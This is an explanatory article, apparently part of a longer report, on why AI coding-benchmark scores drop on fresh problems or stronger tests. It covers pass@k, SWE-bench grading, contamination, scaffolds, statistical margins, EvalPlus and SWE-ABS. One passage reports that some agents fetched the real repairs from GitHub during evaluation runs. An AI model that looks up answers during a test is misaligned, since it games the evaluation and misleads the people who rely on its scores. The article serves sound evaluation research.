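# Gaps between reported coding-benchmark scores and performance on fresh or hardened coding problems

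## How coding benchmarks are scored and why a score can fall on new problems

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way of marking the answers. A developer runs an AI model on every problem, counts the answers that pass, and publishes the percentage. This reported score is the usual evidence that AI models have become better programmers, and it has risen very fast. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the early coding benchmarks as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate one good model from another. SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, has also become saturated. The best model of 2023 repaired 1.96% of the faults. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved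 422 of 447 tasks (94%) from a human-screened version of SWE-bench.

Many models score lower when the problems are new or reworded, or when the tests are stricter. This may be because the model had memorised the public problems, the new problems are harder, or the old tests accepted wrong answers. A single percentage doesn't separate these causes, so this section starts with how scores are calculated.

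### A HumanEval problem and the pass@k score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems written to test Codex. Each problem gives the name and inputs of a Python function with a short description, and the model has to write the rest. One of the easiest asks for a function called `incr_list` that increases every element of a list by 1, and gives the example of `[1, 2, 3]` becoming `[2, 3, 4]`. One line of code solves it: `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then run the function on various inputs and check the outputs. An answer that fails any test counts as wrong.

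Even short functions can be hard for a model to write. The largest Codex model wrote `incr_list` correctly about nine times in ten. It succeeded about one time in six on a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and about one time in two hundred on a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, the main public host for source code, which already contained many solutions to existing exercises. For one programming-contest site, Codeforces, they knew of more than ten public collections of solutions. HumanEval was therefore a fresh test when it was released, but it has been public since then.

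Models answer with some randomness, and the same model may get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The standard measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes all the tests. To estimate it, the tester samples a larger number of answers n, counts the correct ones c, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Take 10 answers of which 3 are correct. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups of five, 21 of them with no correct answer, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Averaging over all the problems gives the benchmark score.

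Chen and colleagues show that using the 30% success rate to compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, is a biased estimate. It tends to be too low because it treats each answer as if it were put back before the next is drawn.

Scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of problems at pass@1 and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem. Comparing one developer's pass@1 with another's pass@10 would therefore show a large gap even if the models were equally capable.

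### Grading a SWE-bench task

Programmers spend little of their time on isolated functions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from repairs that people had already made. The researchers began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each repair and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

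The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair. It does not get the tests, or the gold patch, which is the human-written code change that originally resolved the task. To grade an answer, the benchmark's software resets the project to its old state, adds the tests, applies the model's change and runs them. Two lists of tests settle the result:

- Tests that must start to pass. These fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, and they check that the model has dealt with the issue.
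- Tests that must keep passing. These pass both with and without the gold patch, and they check that the model has broken nothing else.

Every test on both lists has to pass. A test that produces no result counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the gold patch for a small example of this, a task from the web framework Django. Django's rule for valid usernames accepted names that ended with a line break. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in the rule's pattern, in two places. A test that checks that such a name is rejected would fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A test that checks that ordinary names are still accepted would pass on both.

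Most tasks are bigger. The average gold patch changes 32.8 lines, and the average task has about 121 tests, 9 of which must go from failing to passing. But only 40% of the tasks have two or more such tests, so in the other 60%, whether the issue counts as fixed depends on a single test.

In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, the version that developers usually report. SWE-Bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages, 731 of them public. It uses the same style of grading, and models at first scored far lower on it.

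### What can bring a score down

Suppose a model scores 90% on a public benchmark and 78% on a new set of problems. At least six things could explain the 12-point gap, and several usually contribute at once.

People suspect contamination first, meaning that the model's training data contained the public problems, their solutions or close copies, but not the new problems. *LeakScale* (2026) argues that a problem can appear in training data without changing how the model behaves, and that a small benchmark-specific association can change the model's answers without leaving any obvious matching text. A model with web access can also look up an answer it never memorised. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

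A score may fall on new problems because of faulty grading. A false pass, in which the tests accept a wrong solution, raises the score. For example, a version of `incr_list` that leaves negative numbers unchanged handles both examples printed in the problem, which contain no negative numbers, and would pass if the tests contained none either. False passes were common enough in HumanEval that scores fell when *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests. A false failure, in which the tests reject a correct solution, lowers the score. This can happen when the tests call a function by a name that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's reviewers found many such faults in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Two problem sets with tests of different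 quality will therefore give different scores for the same skill.

Scores may fall on new tasks because those tasks are harder. Liu and Han's data show how large the effect of difficulty alone can be. They divided SWE-bench Verified by how long human annotators thought each task would take. Claude Opus 5.5, working in the Claude Code software, solved 94% of the general pool and 80 to 82% of the 45 tasks rated at an hour or more. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much weaker model, went from 70% to 24%. Both groups of tasks come from the same benchmark and have been public for the same length of time. If the hard tasks had been presented as a "fresh" benchmark, a reader might well have attributed the whole drop to memorisation.

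Contamination is also easy to confuse with skill that works only on familiar kinds of problems. A model trained on thousands of short Python exercises may do very well on a new exercise of the same kind but badly on a problem that needs the same reasoning in an unusual form. It has learned a real skill rather than memorised answers, but that skill is narrower than its score suggests. New problems in the same style will not reveal this limit, so testers have to change the style, language or rules.

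Scores may also differ because of the scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and retry. Claude 2 scored 1.96% on SWE-bench in 2023 with almost no scaffold. It read files that a keyword search had picked out and wrote its change in one attempt. Scaffolds account for part of the rise in scores since then. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

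These figures probably overstate the usual effect. Most such comparisons use one run per scaffold, and the scaffolds are often not equally well integrated with the benchmark. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary on their own. On their larger task set, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold also had little effect, accounting for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the choice of task. However, the exceptions are large and hard to predict. In Liu and Han's tests, the OpenCode scaffold trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A ten-point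 gap between scores from two different scaffolds could therefore be due entirely to the scaffolds.

Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limit than under the strictest. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

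The remaining cause is chance. It needs some arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easier once there is a definition of the gap.

### The gap against a matched control

The cleanest way to look for contamination is to build a matched control, an unseen set of problems made to be as hard as the public set, and to test the same model on both with the same scaffold, budget and standard of grading. Then

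gap = score on the public set − score on the matched control.

If the new problems matched the public ones perfectly in difficulty, a gap larger than chance would have to come from the model's exposure to the public problems, but nobody can guarantee a perfect match. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes the gap as the sum of an exposure effect and the gap that the same model would have shown without exposure to the benchmark. Testers can measure the sum, but they can never observe the second term for a model that has already been exposed. Asking people to rate the problems' difficulty doesn't solve this, because the problems that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for a particular model.

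A comparison model that has seen neither set offers a way out. With invented numbers:

| | Public set | New set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Comparison model, which has seen neither set | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The comparison model cannot have memorised any of the problems, so its 4-point drop measures how much harder the new set is. Subtracting this from the 12-point drop leaves 8 points attributable to exposure.

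This assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one starts at 90% and the other at 70%. It is just as reasonable to assume that difficulty multiplies both models' failure rates by the same factor. The comparison model's failure rate rose by about 13%, from 30% to 34%. The same proportional rise would take the model under test from 10% to 11.3%. It actually failed 22%, so exposure would account for nearly 11 points. The data don't show which assumption is right, but the choice matters much less when the two models are about equally strong.

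It is very hard to find a reference model that is strong enough to compare the difficulty of the two problem sets but has not trained on the public one. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a panel of reference models that either predate the benchmark or have training data that someone has verified as clean. Few developers publish their training data, so for most purposes the panel would be limited to old models, which are weak. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, solved 11.4%. A model that scores zero on the public set cannot score lower on the new one, so the tester cannot use it to compare their difficulty. A recent model would be strong enough, but it has trained on text collected after the benchmark became public.

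Researchers can instead create the exposure themselves, by training one copy of a model on the benchmark problems and comparing it with a copy that has not seen them. Opoku and Banahene did a version of this with school arithmetic problems and four small open models. Training on a problem raised accuracy by 25 points on its exact wording, compared with problems they had held back, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing only the original wording with the paraphrases would have shown a gap of about 6 points and missed roughly three quarters of the effect (their interval for the missed share runs from 50% to 113%). A reworded copy of a public problem is therefore a poor matched control, because it keeps the old answer and a model that has memorised that answer will often match the new wording to it. The experiment used arithmetic problems and deliberate, concentrated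 leaks, so the proportion may well be different for code, but the direction should be the same.

### How much of a gap could be chance

A benchmark is a sample from all the problems its makers might have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula. For a score s, as a fraction, on n problems that a model either solves or fails, the standard error is

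√( s(1−s) / n )

and the true score should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one in 95% of cases. At 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems the standard error is 2.3 points and the margin is about 4.6 points either way. Two models at 88% and 92% are therefore hard to tell apart from their totals alone. At 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified the margin is 3.5 points.

Subtracting one score from another gives a wider margin of error, because the difference includes the errors of both. For two independent sets, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. If both sets in the invented example have 164 problems, the 12-point gap has a margin of about 8 points and is probably real. The 8 points left after subtracting the comparison model's gap depend on four scores and have a margin of nearly 13 points, so the true difference could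 easily be zero. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the margin, because strong and weak models tend to fail the same problems and some of the error cancels out. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, the margin is still about 9 points. Without this problem-by-problem comparison, each set would need about 420 problems before an 8-point remainder exceeded its margin of error. Most coding benchmarks with a hand-built control are smaller than this.

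The formula also assumes that problems are independent of one another, but those in SWE-bench are not fully independent. Django alone supplies 850 of the 2,294 original tasks, and a model that is good at Django will do better on many of them. Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error up to three times as large on some reading tests. That factor may not apply to code, but margins that ignore this clustering are probably too narrow.

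Scores also vary by chance from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. The score of an unchanged system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely next word every time, did not remove the variation. This variation can distort comparisons between systems. In an example from Jarmak (2026), *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one system led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a single task on which it led by 0.300. After three runs of each system, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035, and the lead on that task was exactly zero.

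Small gaps between scores deserve little weight. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 12 points only about half the time, while a comparison on 445 tasks would detect a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time.

### Points, percentages and failures

The same drop in score can look small or large depending on how it is measured. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has lost 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 16%, but its failure rate has quadrupled from 5% to 20%. A model that falls from 40% to 25% has also lost 15 points, but its relative drop is 38% and its failure rate has risen by only a quarter, from 60% to 75%.

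A fall in score can be validly measured in percentage points, as a relative drop, or as a rise in failures. Someone who has to check the model's code by hand will care most about failures, which can multiply near the top of the scale while the score barely changes. Relative drops make weak models look fragile because the fall is divided by a low starting score. Percentage points are the easiest to compare between studies, provided the starting score is reported too. The main problem is that papers and news reports often write "a 15% drop" without saying whether they mean percentage points or a relative drop.

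### Two precedents from outside coding

Image recognition researchers faced the same question before language models could program. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s progress in the field meant a higher score on its public test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images from the same website and a similar period, and had workers label them under the original instructions. Every model did worse, generally by 11 to 14 points, of which chance could explain about one. The best model's score fell from 83% to 72%.

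Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new images because those images were a little harder. By keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, they could reproduce the original scores almost exactly. If a decade of tuning had instead made models good at the original images and little else, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the rankings hardly changed. The model that had ranked first came third, the one that had ranked fourth came first, and AlexNet, which had set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was 64th on both lists.

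The matching of the two image sets relied on how often human workers picked an image as a good example of its label, and this introduced a statistical bias. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured those rates again and corrected for the bias. They found that it explained most of the 11.7-point drop, leaving only 3.6 points unexplained.

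Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images, and on the new version the strongest model lost 2.9 points while the weakest lost 12.5. If coding models behave the same way, harder problems will lower a weak comparison model's score more than a strong model's. Subtracting the weak model's drop from the strong model's will then understate how much of the strong model's drop came from exposure.

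The closest precedent for language models is in arithmetic. GSM8k is a public set of school word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a similar private set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from any AI model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then used human annotators to test whether the two sets were comparable. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes they solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues could find only two comparison models that had not been exposed to GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and both were far weaker than the models they wanted to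 judge.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at nearly every size. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Models overfitted to the old set could still solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

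Zhang and colleagues also asked whether memorisation explained the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to show larger gaps, but the correlation was a moderate 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models showed hardly any gap even though their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers had collected training problems resembling the benchmark, or had used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. Either practice can raise a public score even if the model has never seen a test question.

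## The same problems graded with stronger tests

Researchers can regrade models' existing answers to the same problems with stronger tests, which avoids the question of whether old and new problems are equally hard. If the score falls, neither memorisation nor harder problems can be the reason, because only the tests have changed. The fall measures the share of answers that the original tests wrongly passed, provided the stronger tests reject only wrong answers.

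That condition needs checking. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests to a fixed set of answers can never raise the score, because an answer has to pass every test. A test that demands something the problem never asked for lowers the score just as a good test does. Stronger tests also don't correct for contamination, since a model that has memorised the right answer will pass both the old tests and the new ones.

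### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a system that automatically adds tests to an existing benchmark. For each HumanEval problem, the researchers showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some of the existing test inputs, and asked for inputs that would be difficult to handle. This produced about 30 new inputs per problem. A program then made many more by randomly altering these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.

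Some altered inputs are invalid for the problem, such as negative numbers given to a function meant only for positive ones, and a solution shouldn't fail for mishandling them. The researchers therefore wrote conditions that every input must meet for 83 of the 164 problems, and the program discarded inputs that broke them. Running the reference solution on the remaining inputs gave the expected outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764, though a few problems with over 100 tests raise the original average.

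One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer sorted the common elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't keep its contents in sorted order. The numbers happened to come out in the right order on the original test inputs, so the answer passed. But when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`, the function returned `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

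On the new HumanEval+ tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. GPT-4 failed 20 more of the 164 problems, which doubled its failure rate. The paper's headline result is that scores fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts, but these are relative drops. InCoder, a weak open model, fell from 15.9% to 12.2%, a relative drop of 23%. Two other open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones, although WizardCoder led by only two problems.

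The researchers also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. EvalPlus uses the reference solutions to determine the correct output, so the researchers rewrote and tested all of them first.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. A reduced version with about 16 tests per problem gave GPT-4 a score of 78.0%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. Tests that had caught other models' wrong answers were much more useful than tests chosen to cover more of the code. GPT-4 scored 78.7% when graded on the first kind, and 86.0% when graded on just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution.

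### Writing extra tests for repository tasks

A HumanEval function takes some values and returns a value, so random inputs can test much of its behaviour. Testing a change to a project such as Django is harder, because the change may affect several files and someone has to work out which behaviour to test and how to set up the test.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to read the issue and the codebase, find where new tests belonged, and write them. The researchers ran these tests on the gold patch and on patches from agents (models together with their scaffolds) that had already passed the original tests. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases where the results differed. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test had data missing from both the x and the y values. An IBM agent's patch passed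 that test, but it removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it failed when only x had missing values.

UTBoost found tests that were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them.

Boxi Yu, the first author of that work, was also first author of a more aggressive attempt a year later. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write the tests and then to attack them:

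1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes a wider set of tests.
2. It looks through its own tests for details that only the gold patch would satisfy, and loosens them. For a task from the astronomy library Astropy, it had written a test that required one exact error message. The loosened test checks only for a few key words and the names of the right columns.
3. A program traces which lines of code the gold patch depends on and which lines depend on it, within the same function or class. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that the current tests never run.
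4. GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches per task, designed to slip past the existing tests. In another Astropy task, the software had to recognise the marker "NO" in any mix of capital and small letters. The wrong patch recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests tried only the first two.
5. Three AI judgements, decided by majority vote, settle whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. In a sample of 100, these votes agreed with human judgement 98% of the time.
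6. If a wrong patch passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test that catches it and that the gold patch still passes. If a patch that behaves correctly fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The last step protects against false passes better than against false failures. In step 4, GPT-5 is told to write only wrong patches, so it produces a correct alternative only when it fails to write a wrong one. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, the "alternative" is the gold patch with a comment missing, so it could never reveal a test that is too strict.

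### How far the scores fell

The 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025 had produced 11,041 passing patches in total. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and the agents' average score fell by 14.56 points. The top agent, TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth.

UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches and lowered the average score by 0.70 points. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues count a task as strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass now fails. By this measure, UTBoost strengthened 10 of the 500 tasks and SWE-ABS strengthened 251. (UTBoost's own count of 26 came from an older set of agents.) The criterion is easy to meet because each task has 22 passing patches on average, so the figure of 251 doesn't mean that half the tasks had useless tests.

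The adversarial stage explains less of the difference from UTBoost than one might expect. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of the tests as they added each stage:

| Tests used | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first set | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With added tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With added tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.56 points |

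About 70% of the fall came from the first set of tests. UTBoost was built on GPT-4o, and much of the improvement since then probably came from using a better model to write the tests. Tests designed to cover more lines of code added about one point to the fall, and tests designed to catch wrong patches added another three. In HumanEval+, too, tests chosen for coverage added little, and tests based on wrong answers accounted for most of the effect.

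How far scores fall also depends on which model writes the tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 50 tasks with GLM-4.7, an open model. GLM-4.7 and GPT-5 each strengthened the tests for 31 tasks, but the average score fell by 15.93 points with GLM-4.7's tests and by 19.40 with GPT-5's.

TRAE's drop from first to fifth deserves little attention. The original top five were within 2.4 points of one another, which is less than the margin of error for a score on 500 tasks. The results for the same model in different scaffolds are more informative. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line, while the other two scaffolds in this table are more elaborate:

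| Model | Scaffold | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 54.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Sonar Foundation Agent | 75.0% | 64.2% |

The fuller scaffold raised scores by 3 to 4 points on the original tests and by 9 to 10 points on the stronger ones. The exact sizes are uncertain because each agent has only one set of answers, but both models show the same pattern. Weak tests seem to have hidden some of the benefit of a better scaffold, perhaps because checking its work more thoroughly doesn't raise a model's score when the tests miss the errors it fixes.

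Weak tests distorted the comparison between old and new models much less. With stronger tests, GPT-4o's score in mini-SWE-agent fell from 23.2% to 16.8%, and Claude 4.5 Opus's fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. Claude lost more points because it had more passing patches, but GPT-4o lost a larger share of them (28% against 22%). Claude still solved more than three times as many tasks. Its lead shrank from 51 points to 41, so false passes account for only about a fifth of the original gap.

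### Whether the rejected patches are really wrong

Some patches that pass the original tests are clearly wrong. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that creates a new record from an existing one. The task was to make the button depend on whether the user has permission to add records. One agent's patch required permission to both add and change records, so a user who could only add and view records still wouldn't see the button. The original tests didn't include such a user.

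Yu and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The rest had wrong data types, mishandled edge cases or other errors. They had no category for correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so their counts can't show how often that happened.

The task they chose to illustrate the problem, django-10973, is much harder to judge. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring suggested a tidier way for Django to start the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database system, by calling Python's `subprocess.run` function and passing the database password in the environment variable PGPASSWORD.

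Environment variables have to be strings, so the gold patch stores `str(passwd)`, which converts a number to text. Patches from 25 agents, including TRAE, stored `passwd` unchanged. All 25 passed the original tests, which used only string passwords such as `'secret'`, but failed the new test, which used an integer password.

The task did not state this requirement. Bowring's three-sentence description says that the change would make the code simpler and more reliable, and it mentions neither numeric passwords nor any conversion. The patches do what Bowring asked for. They are less robust than the gold patch, because they crash if someone types a numeric password into Django's settings without quotation marks. One can argue that this makes them wrong, since Python programmers should know that environment variables must be strings. Still, passwords are normally strings, and nothing in the issue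 suggests that anyone had trouble with other kinds. It is fair to measure robustness, but odd to say that these patches failed to resolve the issue. That so many agents left out the same conversion also suggests that it wasn't an obvious part of the task.

Only 7 of the 100 sampled patches had a wrong data type as their main fault, so most of the rejections would stand even if these cases were excluded. A more general check is to look for tests that require details specific to the gold patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found such tests in 53 tasks. In one task, from the testing tool pytest, the program crashed when it tried to display certain data, and the gold patch displayed the data in at most 42 characters. The issue did not call for that limit, but a generated test enforced it, so a patch that fixed the crash but printed a longer line would have failed.

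Yu and colleagues corrected or removed these tests before calculating their final results. They report a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 of 500 tasks), meaning the rate at which tests reject correct code. Wu and colleagues object that this figure is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues don't report the share of correct patches rejected, before or after the corrections.

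If one ignores the new tests for all 53 corrected tasks, SWE-ABS rejects 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, and the average score falls by 11.22 points instead of 14.56. Even after correction, 45 of the 53 tasks (85%) still had at least one rejected patch, compared with 46% of the other tasks. The original tests for these tasks may have been unusually weak, but the corrections may also have left some of the new tests too strict, so 11 points is a safer estimate than 15.

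*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents on the same benchmark, using a different method and more human checking. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the projects' existing tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

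They then used an AI model to write tests that would give different results on an agent's patch and the gold patch. The model succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches. A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points that had imaginary coordinates.

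Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that about 11% of passing patches are certainly wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about 6 points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The 20% from SWE-ABS lies between these figures, though it comes from newer agents. These results suggest that around a tenth of passing patches are plainly wrong, and that whether many of the others count as wrong depends on how much unstated behaviour a programmer should be expected to get right.

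Automatically written tests in general also call for some caution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) pairs 619 repository tasks with many agent-written patches and measures whether tests written by AI models accept the correct patches and reject the wrong ones. According to figures in Wu and colleagues, the best of the main configurations produced tests that failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch for 59% of the tasks. Its tests also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9% of the tasks. This standard is very demanding because one misjudged patch fails the whole task, and the labels for correct patches come from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests. SWE-ABS benefited from repeated corrections and human inspection, but a test that works on the gold patch may well misjudge other patches.

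### Harder tasks are not better graded

In the results that Yu and colleagues used, the best agent solved only 45.89% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They applied SWE-ABS to 150 of these tasks and strengthened the tests for 97 of them (64.7%). The average score on this sample fell by 16.46 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

The two rates are not perfectly comparable. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes the rate for SWE-Bench Pro look higher, and patches were available from only 13 agents, which makes it look lower. But there is no sign that the harder benchmark has better tests. This is probably because both benchmarks use tests by the original developers, who wrote them to confirm that one particular change worked and had no need to anticipate every mistake somebody else might make. So stricter grading probably doesn't explain why agents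 score so much lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-ABS strengthened 75% of the Python tasks, a little over 60% of those in Go and JavaScript, and 2 of the 11 in TypeScript. Eleven tasks are too few to show that the TypeScript tests are better than the others.

### The effect of the scorer

A score also depends on the software that runs the tests and reads the results. SWE-bench's software uses text patterns to find the name of each test in a log. Some Django tests print a description on a second line, and the software recorded one of these, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. UTBoost, by Yu and colleagues, found errors of this kind in the test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

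Most of these errors did not affect the outcome. But after the researchers repaired the software and the lists, 79 patches that had passed failed, almost as many as the 92 that their new tests rejected. Together, the two corrections lowered the score of Amazon's agent, the leader at the time, from 55.0% to 53.6%, and that of the second-placed agent, devlo, from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving the two tied.

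A scoring program can also make results look too low. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) scored the same answers with two programs. The answers came from three versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 164 HumanEval problems and 257 problems from MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Scores were 0.6 to 2.6 points higher with the second program. The first program couldn't process the tests for eleven of the HumanEval problems and gave every answer to them a zero.

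Those differences are averages over both benchmarks, and the effect on HumanEval alone can be larger. The biggest difference was for the original Qwen model at pass@128, where its average score rose from 41.57% to 44.18%. Its MBPP score was the same under both programs, so the whole change came from HumanEval, where its score rose by about 6.7 points. That is more than half the drop in GPT-4's score when EvalPlus added hundreds of tests per problem.

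Replacing the tests with an AI judge changed the results far more. A larger Qwen model, which read the answers without running them, approved 84% of the original model's answers, while only 34% passed the tests. It also approved 61% of the invalid Python answers from one of the retrained versions. The judge was too lenient, but the tests also failed correct code. MBPP's instructions don't give the function name that its tests use, so a correct function with a different name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names and had the original model answer again, its pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12% to 79%.

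## Expert review of benchmark tasks and of code that passes

Like the tests in MBPP, those in benchmarks built from real software projects can reject correct code. When a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be wrong, and someone has to read both, along with the issue, to decide. OpenAI has hired engineers to do this for tasks that models often fail. Other groups have asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to judge code that passes.

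### OpenAI's two audits

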